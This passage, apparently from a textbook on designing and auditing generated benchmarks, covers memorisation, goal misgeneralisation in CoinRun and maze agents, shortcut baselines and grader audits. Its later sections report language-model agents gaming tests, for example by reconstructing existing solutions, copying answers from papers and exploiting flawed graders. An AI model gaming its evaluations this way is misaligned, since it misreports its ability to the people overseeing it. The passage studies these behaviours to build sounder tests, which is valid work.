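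Most of the models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. This would be expected if the models had partly memorised the originals, although some of the new numbers may also have made the arithmetic harder. The researchers then added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as that a few of the fruits someone had picked were smaller than average. Scores fell by up to 65 per cent. These results are for models from 2024, but comparing original questions with new versions is still useful.

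Fresh versions of a task prevent a model from reusing a memorised answer, but it can still reuse a memorised method. Consider the template "Mia buys *a* pens at *b* coins each and pays with *c* coins. How much change does she get?" A model trained on this template needs only to find the three numbers and compute *c* − *ab*, without having to interpret the question. This formula works for any numbers, but gives the wrong answer if the question adds that Mia returned one of the pens. A model can therefore do equally well on old and fresh versions of a template and still fail on slightly different problems.

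As with mazes, a tester can split the problems in several ways. Holding out numbers, whole templates or whole types of problem excludes progressively more kinds of practice from training. A tester can also hold out a form of presentation. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on planning problems written as code, as graphs or in ordinary language, then tested every model on all three forms. It counts an improvement over the model's performance before this training as transfer only if the improvement is statistically significant.

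Tests can extrapolate in reasoning depth much as they do in maze size. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained models on generated reasoning problems up to a certain depth and tested them on deeper ones. Training on deeper problems extended the range of depths the models could solve, but even the models trained on the deepest problems did no better than chance at about three times their training depth. Testing on new problems at the training depths would not have revealed this limit.

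### Practice on public generators

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators for tasks such as algebra, logic, graph problems and games. Each has adjustable difficulty and a program that checks the answers. The collection is public and intended for training by reinforcement learning as well as for testing, so a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model trained on the generators. Outsiders usually do not know this. If two models both solve 80 per cent of the tasks and only one has trained on the generators, the other's score is stronger evidence that it can solve unfamiliar tasks.

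A developer who controls the training can hold out whole generators, for example by training on 80 and testing on the other 20. This gives a much better idea of how the model would do on an unfamiliar type of task, but 20 generators give an imprecise estimate. If a model solves either all or none of each generator's tasks, the standard error of a 50 per cent success rate is about 11 percentage points, however many tasks the test contains.

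Another way to find out what practice teaches is to test models on benchmarks that did not come from the generator. Several studies from 2026 did this, and they found that some of the benefit carries over:

- Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, argue that existing generators often depend on fixed puzzles or templates. Their own generators vary more of the problem, for example by inventing the rules of a planning task as well as its starting position. Mixing the resulting tasks into a model's early training improved its reasoning on other benchmarks without making it worse at modelling ordinary text.
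- *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that early training on abstract generated data improved results on two benchmarks of common-sense reasoning.
- *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* started from a model that averaged 49.4 per cent on outside benchmarks. After about 100 steps of training on generated problems, the average rose by 2.3 points with the logically simplest problems and by 6.3 points with the most expressive ones.

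These gains are evidence that models learn more from a generator than its templates. But a score on the generator can overstate general improvement, since it can rise much more than results elsewhere. To show how much of an improvement is general, a tester has to report both.

The choice of outside benchmark also needs care. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning Core* (2026), compares four collections of generated tasks by continuing a model's training with and without them. All four helped in at least some settings, but the most helpful one depended on the model and the length of training. The paper also includes a test of 50 Reasoning Gym tasks selected by their effect on a development set, and concludes that narrowing a collection this way can reduce overall transfer.

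Both the development set and part of the final test came from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers used its language tasks for development, because these resemble the generated tasks less, and kept its algorithmic tasks for the final test. This made them less likely to select generators just for imitating the benchmark. But the algorithmic tasks are closer to what the models had practised, so improvement on them is weaker evidence of general reasoning than improvement on the other benchmarks, which include reading comprehension and school science questions.

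## Shortcuts built into generated levels

Holding out seeds, sizes or colours does not help against a regularity that every level shares. If a generator always puts the goal in the same corner, an agent can learn to go to that corner and will pass every training and test level without looking for the goal. Going to the corner is then a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most or all generated levels but not everywhere.

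### Coins that are always on the right

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

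The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If an agent instead gets stuck or runs into the first enemy, its skills have failed. Both failures can produce the same low score, so the score alone does not distinguish them.

The 100,000 levels differed only in their obstacles, so the agents had to learn to run and jump but not to look for the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the goal's position has to vary too.

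Agents missed the coin much less often when it was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, or about 2,000. Larger shares helped further.

#### Collecting the coin by accident

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes run into a coin in its path. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how many times the agent touched it anyway. Agents that had trained only with the coin on the right missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so seeing the coin may have had a small effect on them.

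Without such a baseline, the score can be very misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a program that ignored the screen and cycled through three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50 per cent.

With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 points is far too large to be chance, but it is poor evidence that the agent had learned to seek the coin. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it got further and passed more coins. Armstrong and colleagues also saw it jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The invisible coin is the better baseline because it measures how many coins an equally skilled agent would pick up by accident.

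#### Running right or running to the wall

Moving the coin shows that the agent is not looking for coins, but it could be either running right or heading for the wall where the coin used to be. Both behaviors lead to the same place in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

PPO also trains a *critic*, which predicts how much reward the agent will get from its current position. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different proxies from the same levels. A designer who considered and tested only the wall as a proxy would have been wrong about the agent's behaviour.

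### Cheese, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in two maze games. In the first, they trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random inside a small region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

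In the second game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was almost always a good idea. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

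The regularity here was a ratio between two numbers rather than an object's fixed position, and a ratio is much easier to overlook in a generator's code. The maze battery has a similar regularity. It has exactly one key for every door, so an agent that collects every key it can find and then goes to the goal would pass. A maze with a spare key at the end of a long dead end could expose this habit, but only if the detour is penalised enough to show in the results. If reward falls by 0.1 per cent with every step, a 20-step detour lowers the reward by about 2 per cent, which nobody would notice in an average. The designer would have to tighten the step limit or record how many keys the agent picks up.

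### Colour, shape and the training seed

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) suggests that agents do not have a general preference for colour over shape. Shrinking the picture to the size the agent sees made the line disappear about half of the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects. They also used small mazes without dead ends and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the line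 was green, however, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that receives a picture as separate red, green and blue layers can find a yellow line in either the red or the green layer. Training favours neither layer. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the green layer will choose the line, which looks like a preference for shape, while one that relies on the red layer will choose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour. On plain black backgrounds, about half of the agents preferred a red line to a green one, and about half preferred the green line. This preference explained 56 per cent of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line, so the choice of layer is probably an important cause but not the only one.

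Testing a single trained agent is therefore a poor way to find out what agents learn from a set of levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to find a white line, and exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, a researcher who trains ten agents has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing such an agent.

The proxy also depends on what the agent learned before. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, most of them on one object first and then on another. Each agent then chose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair. A single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs that were not used to calculate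 the scores.

In these mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of what the result with the yellow gem seemed to suggest. Crosses attracted agents the most and black the least. Agents that first learned to find one object still valued its features after training on another. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Two agents can therefore train on the same final levels, do equally well on them and still go for different things when the levels change.

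In training, the yellow line's colour and shape predicted the reward equally well. These agents could not tell from the training levels which one the designer intended, so following either was not a mistake. A test with a red line and a yellow gem can reveal what an agent learned, but someone has to decide which choice is correct before the test can be scored.

### Regularities in partners, time and examples

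A generator can also leave things other than the goal fixed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The order changed between episodes, but training always included an expert partner that knew it, and the agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses.

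An agent that moved at random or did nothing would usually have scored about zero. This agent did worse because it used its ability to get past obstacles to collect penalties. To detect such behaviour, a battery must include partners of varying competence, like those in XLand's test set.

Short episodes can also hide a proxy. In another game, the agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters that chased it. Shah and colleagues trained one agent in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always around, so it made sense to look for shields first. When tested in 200-step episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples than an agent trained in long episodes. An agent trained in 100-step episodes had encountered levels without monsters and behaved correctly. Testing the agents only in 25-step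 episodes would not have revealed the problem, however many seeds were used.

Language models can learn such regularities from a few examples. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher model ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, in which it was supposed to ask for the values of any unknowns. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question, such as the value of 6 in 6 + 2. A generator that always puts two unknowns in its expressions would never produce one with none.

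### Distinguishing levels

To catch a proxy, a battery needs levels in which pursuing it leads to a worse result than pursuing the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define such levels formally. As before, let *R(π, c)* be the return that policy *π* can expect on level *c* under the true goal. Let *R̃(π, c)* be the return it would get if reaching the proxy goal earned the reward instead. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

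$$\arg\max_{\pi} \tilde{R}(\pi, c) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} R(\pi, c)$$

A level is *distinguishing* by a margin *δ* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than *δ*. In terms of regret *G*, the condition is

$$\text{there is a } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \tilde{R}(\pi', c) \ \text{ with } \ G(\pi, c) > \delta$$

If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest way to the corner is also the shortest way to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. A level is also non-distinguishing if walls completely enclose the cheese, because no policy can get any reward. This happened in about 7 per cent of the levels in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at random.

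The words "at least one" make the definition too loose for a test. In the 3 by 3 maze, the route from cell 1 to cell 9 runs through cells 2, 5 and 6. Suppose an agent has learned to go to cell 9, and the designer puts the cheese in one of the other seven cells.

| Position of the cheese | What happens to an agent heading for cell 9 |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 or 6 | It runs into the cheese on the way and succeeds |
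| 3, 4, 7 or 8 | It never touches the cheese and fails |

All seven levels count as distinguishing. For instance, with the cheese in cell 5, the episode ends before the agent can get to cell 9. No policy can reach the proxy goal, so every policy, including one that never moves, is equally good at pursuing it. But an agent that heads for cell 9 would pass this level and two of the others, or 43 per cent of the seven. A test designer should therefore keep only the levels that an agent following the proxy would fail, which a program can check by simulating such an agent.

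### How many distinguishing levels training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about when training can produce an agent that follows a proxy. Both assume that training gets within a small amount *ε* of the best possible result.

The first result concerns ordinary training, which aims for a high average return over a fixed distribution of levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the share of distinguishing levels is at most *ε*, then some policy that follows the proxy everywhere has an average return within *ε* of the best. This is because such a policy does as well as possible on all the non-distinguishing levels and can lose at most 1 on each of the others. If 2 per cent of the levels are distinguishing, its average is at most 0.02 below the best, so training that tolerates an error of 0.02 can produce it. But if distinguishing levels make up a share *β* of the levels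 the agent meets later, this policy loses an average of more than *βδ* there.

The second theorem is about training an agent to minimise its regret on whatever distribution of levels is worst for it. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere. A policy that comes within *ε* of this has a regret of at most *ε* on any distribution, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. An agent that ignores the cheese cannot meet this condition, because ignoring the cheese leads to high regret on at least one level.

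The first theorem shows only that a proxy-following policy may result, since training could happen to find a better one. The second assumes that the search can reach the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. It also becomes weaker if the agent cannot see the whole level. If two mazes look identical from the start but require opposite turns, no policy can have zero regret in both.

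#### Experiments with three kinds of maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They compared ordinary training with methods that select levels for high regret (prioritised level replay and ACCEL).

| Game | Proxy goal | Share needed in ordinary training | Training on high-regret levels |
|---|---|---|---|
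| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | All methods worked at 1%, some below that |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Worked at smaller shares |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Worked at smaller shares if the program knew the exact regret |

Below the threshold, these agents still learned to do well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reliably went to the corner or the dish.

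The 1 per cent for Cheese on a Dish depends on how the agent sees the maze. Its observation has several layers, and the researchers marked the dish in six of them and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to notice. When they marked each in a single layer, all the methods were fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. The 2 per cent in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other environments, and it would have been too little for two of these three games.

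Longer training only partly substituted for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, agents with one distinguishing level in 1,000 gradually learned the right goal when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With fewer such levels, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Selecting for regret cannot help a method that only stores and replays levels if the generator never produces a distinguishing level. ACCEL could succeed without such levels in its starting distribution, but only when its edits were allowed to move the cheese.

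The method also needs a good estimate of regret. The usual estimate relies on the agent's own best return so far, and it was badly biased in Keys and Chests. In a level with ten keys and three chests, an agent that wastes time on keys may never have opened more than one chest. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, even though a better agent could open all three. The program therefore missed the levels that would have exposed the problem, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Calculating the exact regret solved this, but the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for every level.

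Selecting levels only for the agent's low scores was not a workable alternative. In Cheese in the Corner, typically about 80 per cent of the levels the program stored were unsolvable, and the agents did not learn to handle even ordinary levels.

### What a proxy-following agent scores in a test

The same arithmetic applies to a test. Suppose the goal is in the corner in 98 per cent of a battery's mazes and elsewhere in the other 2 per cent, which are the distinguishing mazes. An agent that always heads for the corner scores 0.98. A second agent looks for the goal and finds it in 95 per cent of mazes of either kind, so it scores 0.95. More generally, if *d* is the share of distinguishing mazes, the first agent scores 1 − *d* and the second still scores 0.95.

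| Share of distinguishing mazes | Agent that heads for the corner | Agent that looks for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.95 |

If 2 per cent of the mazes are distinguishing, the battery ranks the wrong agent first. The generalisation gap does not reveal the error, since it is about zero for both agents. The agent that looks for the goal ranks first only if more than 5 per cent of the mazes are distinguishing. If the other agent reaches the goal by accident in 43 per cent of those mazes, as in the 3 by 3 maze, the threshold rises to almost 9 per cent.

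Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find such levels. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, the probability that a sample of *n* levels contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

which reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 levels. The 5,400 levels of the maze battery would contain five or six on average. Even then, an agent that failed all of them would lose only a tenth of a percentage point overall, and nobody would notice.

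It is much more efficient to generate levels that distinguish the two agents on purpose and report those results separately. Twenty would be plenty to tell the agents apart, and a hundred would be enough to estimate the second agent's success rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. The designer only has to move the goal in existing mazes, so each new maze has an ordinary counterpart with the same walls.

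An agent may score low on these levels without relying on the shortcut, for example because the route to the new position is longer. The designer can compare mazes with routes of similar length and record where the agent went. An agent that misses the goal and quickly reaches the empty corner is following the proxy, while one that wanders until time runs out may just be bad at mazes.

Moving the goal to one new position is not enough to test for a shortcut. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took a single maze and moved the goal, a piece of cheese, to each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the better methods found it in more positions, but some still failed in others. Levels that expose one proxy also may not expose another. Mazes with the goal away from the corner would expose an agent that heads for the corner, but not one that collects unnecessary keys. The designer therefore has to list what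 the generator never varies, decide which of these features an agent could use as a guide, and make a separate set of levels for each.

### Questions that an agent can answer without looking

Generated reasoning tests can have the same weakness. In Embodied Question Answering, a 2018 test, a program places an agent in a simulated house and asks it a question, such as what colour the car is. The agent is supposed to find the car and look at it before answering. The questions come from templates, and the designers had already removed those whose answers were too predictable.

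*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested a method that answers questions about a house without entering it. The method finds the same question, or the most similar one, in the training set and gives its most common answer. It was right 48.45 per cent of the time, compared with 17.15 per cent for always giving the most common answer in the dataset. The best agent that walked through the house was right 53.58 per cent of the time when it started ten steps from the object, but only 44.32 per cent when it started 50 steps away, which is worse than the method that never enters. Only six of the 933 test questions were missing from the training set, and the others had an uneven spread of answers.

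In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) found that half of the answers to a question about the colour of the bathtub were "grey". A network they trained on the questions alone was right 48.8 per cent of the time, and one they also trained on the pictures from the end of an ideal walk was right 64.0 per cent of the time. The pictures improved accuracy, but a score of 50 per cent on this test is not evidence that an agent used them.

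A generator can prevent this by making the question useless as a guide to the answer. In *IQA*, Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017) built IQUAD V1, a set of more than 75,000 questions about simulated kitchens, and paired each question with several arrangements of objects that lead to different answers. Some kitchens have an apple in the fridge and others don't, so an agent has to open the fridge to find out. When Thomason and colleagues trained a network on these questions alone, it was right 41.7 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. A network that also received a map of all the objects reached 88.3 per cent in new rooms. The two tests use different kinds of question, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the question-only result is good evidence that this particular shortcut has been removed.

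#### Repairing a test afterwards

Removing a shortcut from a finished test is harder. VSI-Bench also uses templates for its questions, which are about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how large the room is. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of its counting questions have the answer 2. They trained a video model on 10,000 other questions from the same templates, then tested it with and without the videos.

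| Questions | Video model | With the videos | Without the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (5,130) | Before practice | 36.7 | 25.9 |
| Original (5,130) | After practice | 57.1 | 44.7 |
| Repaired (2,362) | Before practice | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| Repaired (2,362) | After practice | 48.7 | 32.0 |

On the original questions, practice raised the model's score by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding could therefore have come from learning which answers are common. Testing the model without videos before practice would not have shown how much it could gain this way.

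Brown and colleagues repaired the test by removing the questions that were easiest to guess, such as those about objects whose size hardly varies. This increased the advantage that the videos gave after practice from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. But the repair was incomplete, because practice without the videos still raised the score by 11.7 points.

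The repair also removed more than half of the test and changed the mix of what was left. It removed 85.7 per cent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3 per cent of the easy ones. Discarding unsolvable mazes changes the mix of doors and keys in a similar way. The makers of a video test have little choice, since they cannot add a third chair to a room after filming it. A designer who controls the generator can add the chair, keep the question and make every answer equally common.

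## Auditing the battery and the agents' behaviour

A designer can generate extra levels to counter every shortcut they have listed, but agents may use one they missed. An audit looks for such shortcuts before anyone relies on the scores. The auditors first test agents that should fail, then make small changes to the levels, and finally review what the agents did.

### Running agents that should fail

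The easiest way to audit a battery is to run agents that lack the capability it is meant to test, such as one that does nothing, one that acts at random and one that cannot see the goal. If any of them scores well, the battery is rewarding something other than that capability.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that sent only empty replies passed 38 per cent of the tasks in τ-bench Airline, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent. In this benchmark, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and an agent passes those tasks if it leaves the booking unchanged.

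*CogArena* (2026), a set of psychology experiments for agents, includes a script that presses random keys. In an early version, the script passed four of the checks too easily, so the designers tightened two, replaced one and dropped one. The script still averages 31.31 on the overall score, partly because it always reaches the end of the experiment. An agent that scores 35 is therefore less than four points above random key presses.

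These agents reveal only the shortcuts that take no skill. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin still had to jump over obstacles to reach the right-hand wall, so a low score for random play would not have revealed this shortcut. Zhu and colleagues also recommend running a solver that should pass every task.

### Changing one feature at a time

The two levels in a matched pair differ in a single feature. If that feature should not matter but the agent's results change, the agent probably depends on it. But a change can also make a level harder, so the most informative changes are those that make the level easier.

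In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made such changes to Atari games. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can locate the ball by watching the paddle. Agents played worse when the researchers kept that paddle still while the ball flew towards the agent's side. Across 15 changed games, people who had practised the originals for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the changed version in 13. The scores of IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, fell by more than half in ten. The researchers chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results do not show how common such shortcuts are.

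The maze battery could have a similar weakness. Suppose the generator always puts a locked door on the route to the goal. An agent could learn to fetch the key, go through the door and look for the goal behind it, without planning the whole route. To test whether an agent does this, the designer copies 200 one-door mazes, moves the door in each copy to a dead end and changes nothing else. The copies are easier because the agent no longer needs the key.

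| | Copy solved | Copy not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 124 | 46 | 170 |
| Original not solved | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The agent's success rate falls from 85 to 68 per cent. If the position of the door made no difference, the 58 mazes with different results would split about evenly between the two directions. A split as uneven as 46 to 12 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. With *b* = 46, *c* = 12 and *n* = 200, the standard error of the 17-point drop is

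$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 3.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

Two separate sets of 200 mazes would have given about 4.2 points. The pairs are slightly more precise and also give the designer a list of 46 mazes to examine.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If 29 mazes had changed from success to failure and 29 from failure to success, the two success rates would be equal even though the results differed in 58 mazes. The designer should therefore report both counts. If the agent picks its actions partly at random, some results will differ by chance, and playing each original maze twice shows how many.

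Matched pairs also work for office tasks. *WorkWorlds* (2026) gave language-model agents the same tasks in a simulated company that existed before the tasks and in a smaller environment built around each task. Agents did better in the smaller environment on seven of eight tasks. Agents that found the relevant evidence passed about equally often in both (84.2 per cent in the company and 82.7 per cent in the smaller environment), so most of the difference came from how often agents found it. A generator that invents only the records a task needs may therefore make searching too easy.

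### Separating the suspected causes

The drop in the maze example does not show why the agent failed. It may have been heading for the door, or a door in an unfamiliar place may have confused it. The designer can build mazes in which each explanation predicts a different outcome, for example by putting the goal in one branch, the door in another and an empty corner in a third. An agent that opens the door and searches behind it in 15 of 20 such mazes is almost certainly using the door as a guide. An agent that ends up somewhere different each time is probably failing for another reason.

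Some habits, like collecting every key, lower the score too little to be noticed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of a distinguishing level allows for this. When the margin is greater than zero, a level can be neither distinguishing nor non-distinguishing if pursuing the proxy lowers the score, but by less than the margin.

### Looking at unusual scores

The next step is to sort the results and look at the extremes, starting with the highest scores. A score above the supposed maximum, as in AutoEnv's trading game, means that the reward rule or the maximum is wrong.

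Comparing success rates across tasks can also reveal problems. Zhu and colleagues suggest that tasks meant to be easy may be impossible if agents consistently fail them, and that agents may have found a shortcut if they succeed only on hard ones. In the maze battery, it would be worth investigating if agents succeeded more often in large mazes with two doors than in small ones without doors. A task that stronger agents fail more often than weaker ones is also suspicious, because the stronger agents may be following an instruction that the grader ignores.

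This step misses any shortcut that leads to ordinary scores. An agent that solves half of the mazes by planning and another fifth through a shortcut scores 70 per cent, which looks unremarkable.

### Reading the logs

A log records what the agent saw, did and submitted. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that scores alone can misrepresent an agent's ability, fail to predict its usefulness and hide dangerous actions. They recommend first deciding which of these problems to look for, then checking that the logs contain everything needed to recognise it. Reviewers then write a rule for labelling the logs and compare its labels with human ones, preferably on logs they did not use to write the rule. Finally, they check how the labels relate to success, because cheating that occurs almost only in failed runs, for example,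 does little to inflate the average score.

Kirgis and colleagues applied this to 13 models on τ-bench Airline. They looked for tasks that agents almost never solved or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then compared each log with the reference answer, without seeing the official verdict, and people checked the results. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors.

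Removing the flawed tasks raised the average chance of solving a task five times in a row from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The evidence that the tasks were flawed comes from the manual checks, not from this rise, because removing any 25 tasks that nobody solves would double the average. The benchmark had therefore denied credit for correct work, as well as giving credit for empty replies.

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but in the logs, simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often.

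Reading agents' logs is more useful before a battery's release than after. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) runs several frontier agents on every new task and reviews their logs with help from language models. A task goes back for redesign if an agent has found an unintended shortcut or if the task has more than one reasonable answer.

A small sample can miss rare behaviour. If someone reads 30 randomly chosen logs and finds no shortcut, up to about 10 per cent of all runs could still contain one, at the 95 per cent confidence level. It makes sense to also read logs from the highest-scoring runs and from matched pairs with different results.

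### Shortcuts through the grader and the test's files

An agent in a maze can only move, so any shortcut it finds must be in the maze itself. A language-model agent may be able to run commands, read files and search the web, which can also give it access to the grader, leftover solutions and the test's own records. An agent with better technical skills can find more shortcuts of this kind, so a test may become less valid as agents improve.

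In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to get full marks on 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The researchers confirmed an exploit in 409 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. In the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, the share was 53 per cent. Because the models had been told to cheat, these figures measure how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often agents exploit them without being told to.

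Agents look for shortcuts even when they aren't asked to. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave three models ordinary instructions to repair software. In 59 to 91 per cent of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, the models tried to find or reconstruct the existing solution, for instance from the project's public code or from memory. Without internet access, they tried about as often but succeeded much less often. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, successful shortcuts fell from 79 to 34 per cent of runs.

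Zeng and colleagues also tested a repair method in which one language model attacks a grader and another fixes the flaws the first one finds. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 successfully used an exploit fell from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent, while its honest success rate stayed almost the same. When Opus could read the grader's code, the share fell only from 99.3 to 63.1 per cent.

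### One flaw in thousands of tasks

In a generated battery, many tasks share a template and grading code, so one mistake in either can affect all of them. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) reports an example from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. One task asks the agent to request money from colleagues after a dinner. An agent that sends the same request twice still gets full marks, because the grader checks that each required request exists but does not count the requests.

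Abrich made similar edits to the correct solutions for 48 tasks, three from each of 16 templates. The graders accepted an unwanted duplicate in six tasks, all three from each of two templates. Adding one count check per template fixed the problem. Because Abrich designed the edits after reading the grading code, the result does not show how common such flaws are.

The audit should therefore cover every template. If a battery has 1,000 tasks, ten from each of 100 templates, and one template is faulty, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 35 per cent chance of containing none of the faulty ones, whereas a sample with one task from each template is certain to contain one. A flaw in a grader that all the templates use would affect all 1,000 tasks.

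Flaws shared across tasks become more serious if developers also train agents on the battery. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that training tends to suppress exploits that work on few tasks and amplify those that work on many. Training can also reveal flaws that an earlier audit missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during one training run, even though the developers had checked the environments beforehand. Some environments leaked answers, and others had empty instructions or lacked the programs needed for grading.

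### Protocol validity

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call a test's *protocol* valid if an agent needs the intended capability to earn the score. The protocol includes the task, the scoring rule, and the tools, files and feedback available to the agent. To establish that a score is misleading, an auditor has to show that the protocol had an opening, that the opening affected the run, and that the result received credit. An agent that reads a hidden file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score. A grader that accepts an empty submission produces a misleading score even if the agent did not try to cheat.

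Shao and colleagues used a language model to search 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks for this chain of evidence. The search found misleading scores in 331 of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science (67.0 per cent) and in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab (66.7 per cent). The rate was at most 21.7 per cent in every other group of runs, and zero in five of them. Some groups contained only runs that had already looked suspicious, so the rates do not describe whole benchmarks.

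In most of the Frontier Science cases, the agent found the source paper and copied its answer. Searching the web is normal for a research assistant and does not necessarily break a rule. The score is misleading only because the test is meant to measure whether agents can derive the answer themselves.

Where possible, Shao and colleagues compared the score with the one an agent would get without the shortcut:

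$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

In the five cases with a suitable comparison, the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. In one, a generator of cause-and-effect problems always listed causes before their effects. A program that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. This is the same kind of flaw as a coin that is always on the right. The submitted program does not look like cheating unless the reader knows how the generator works.

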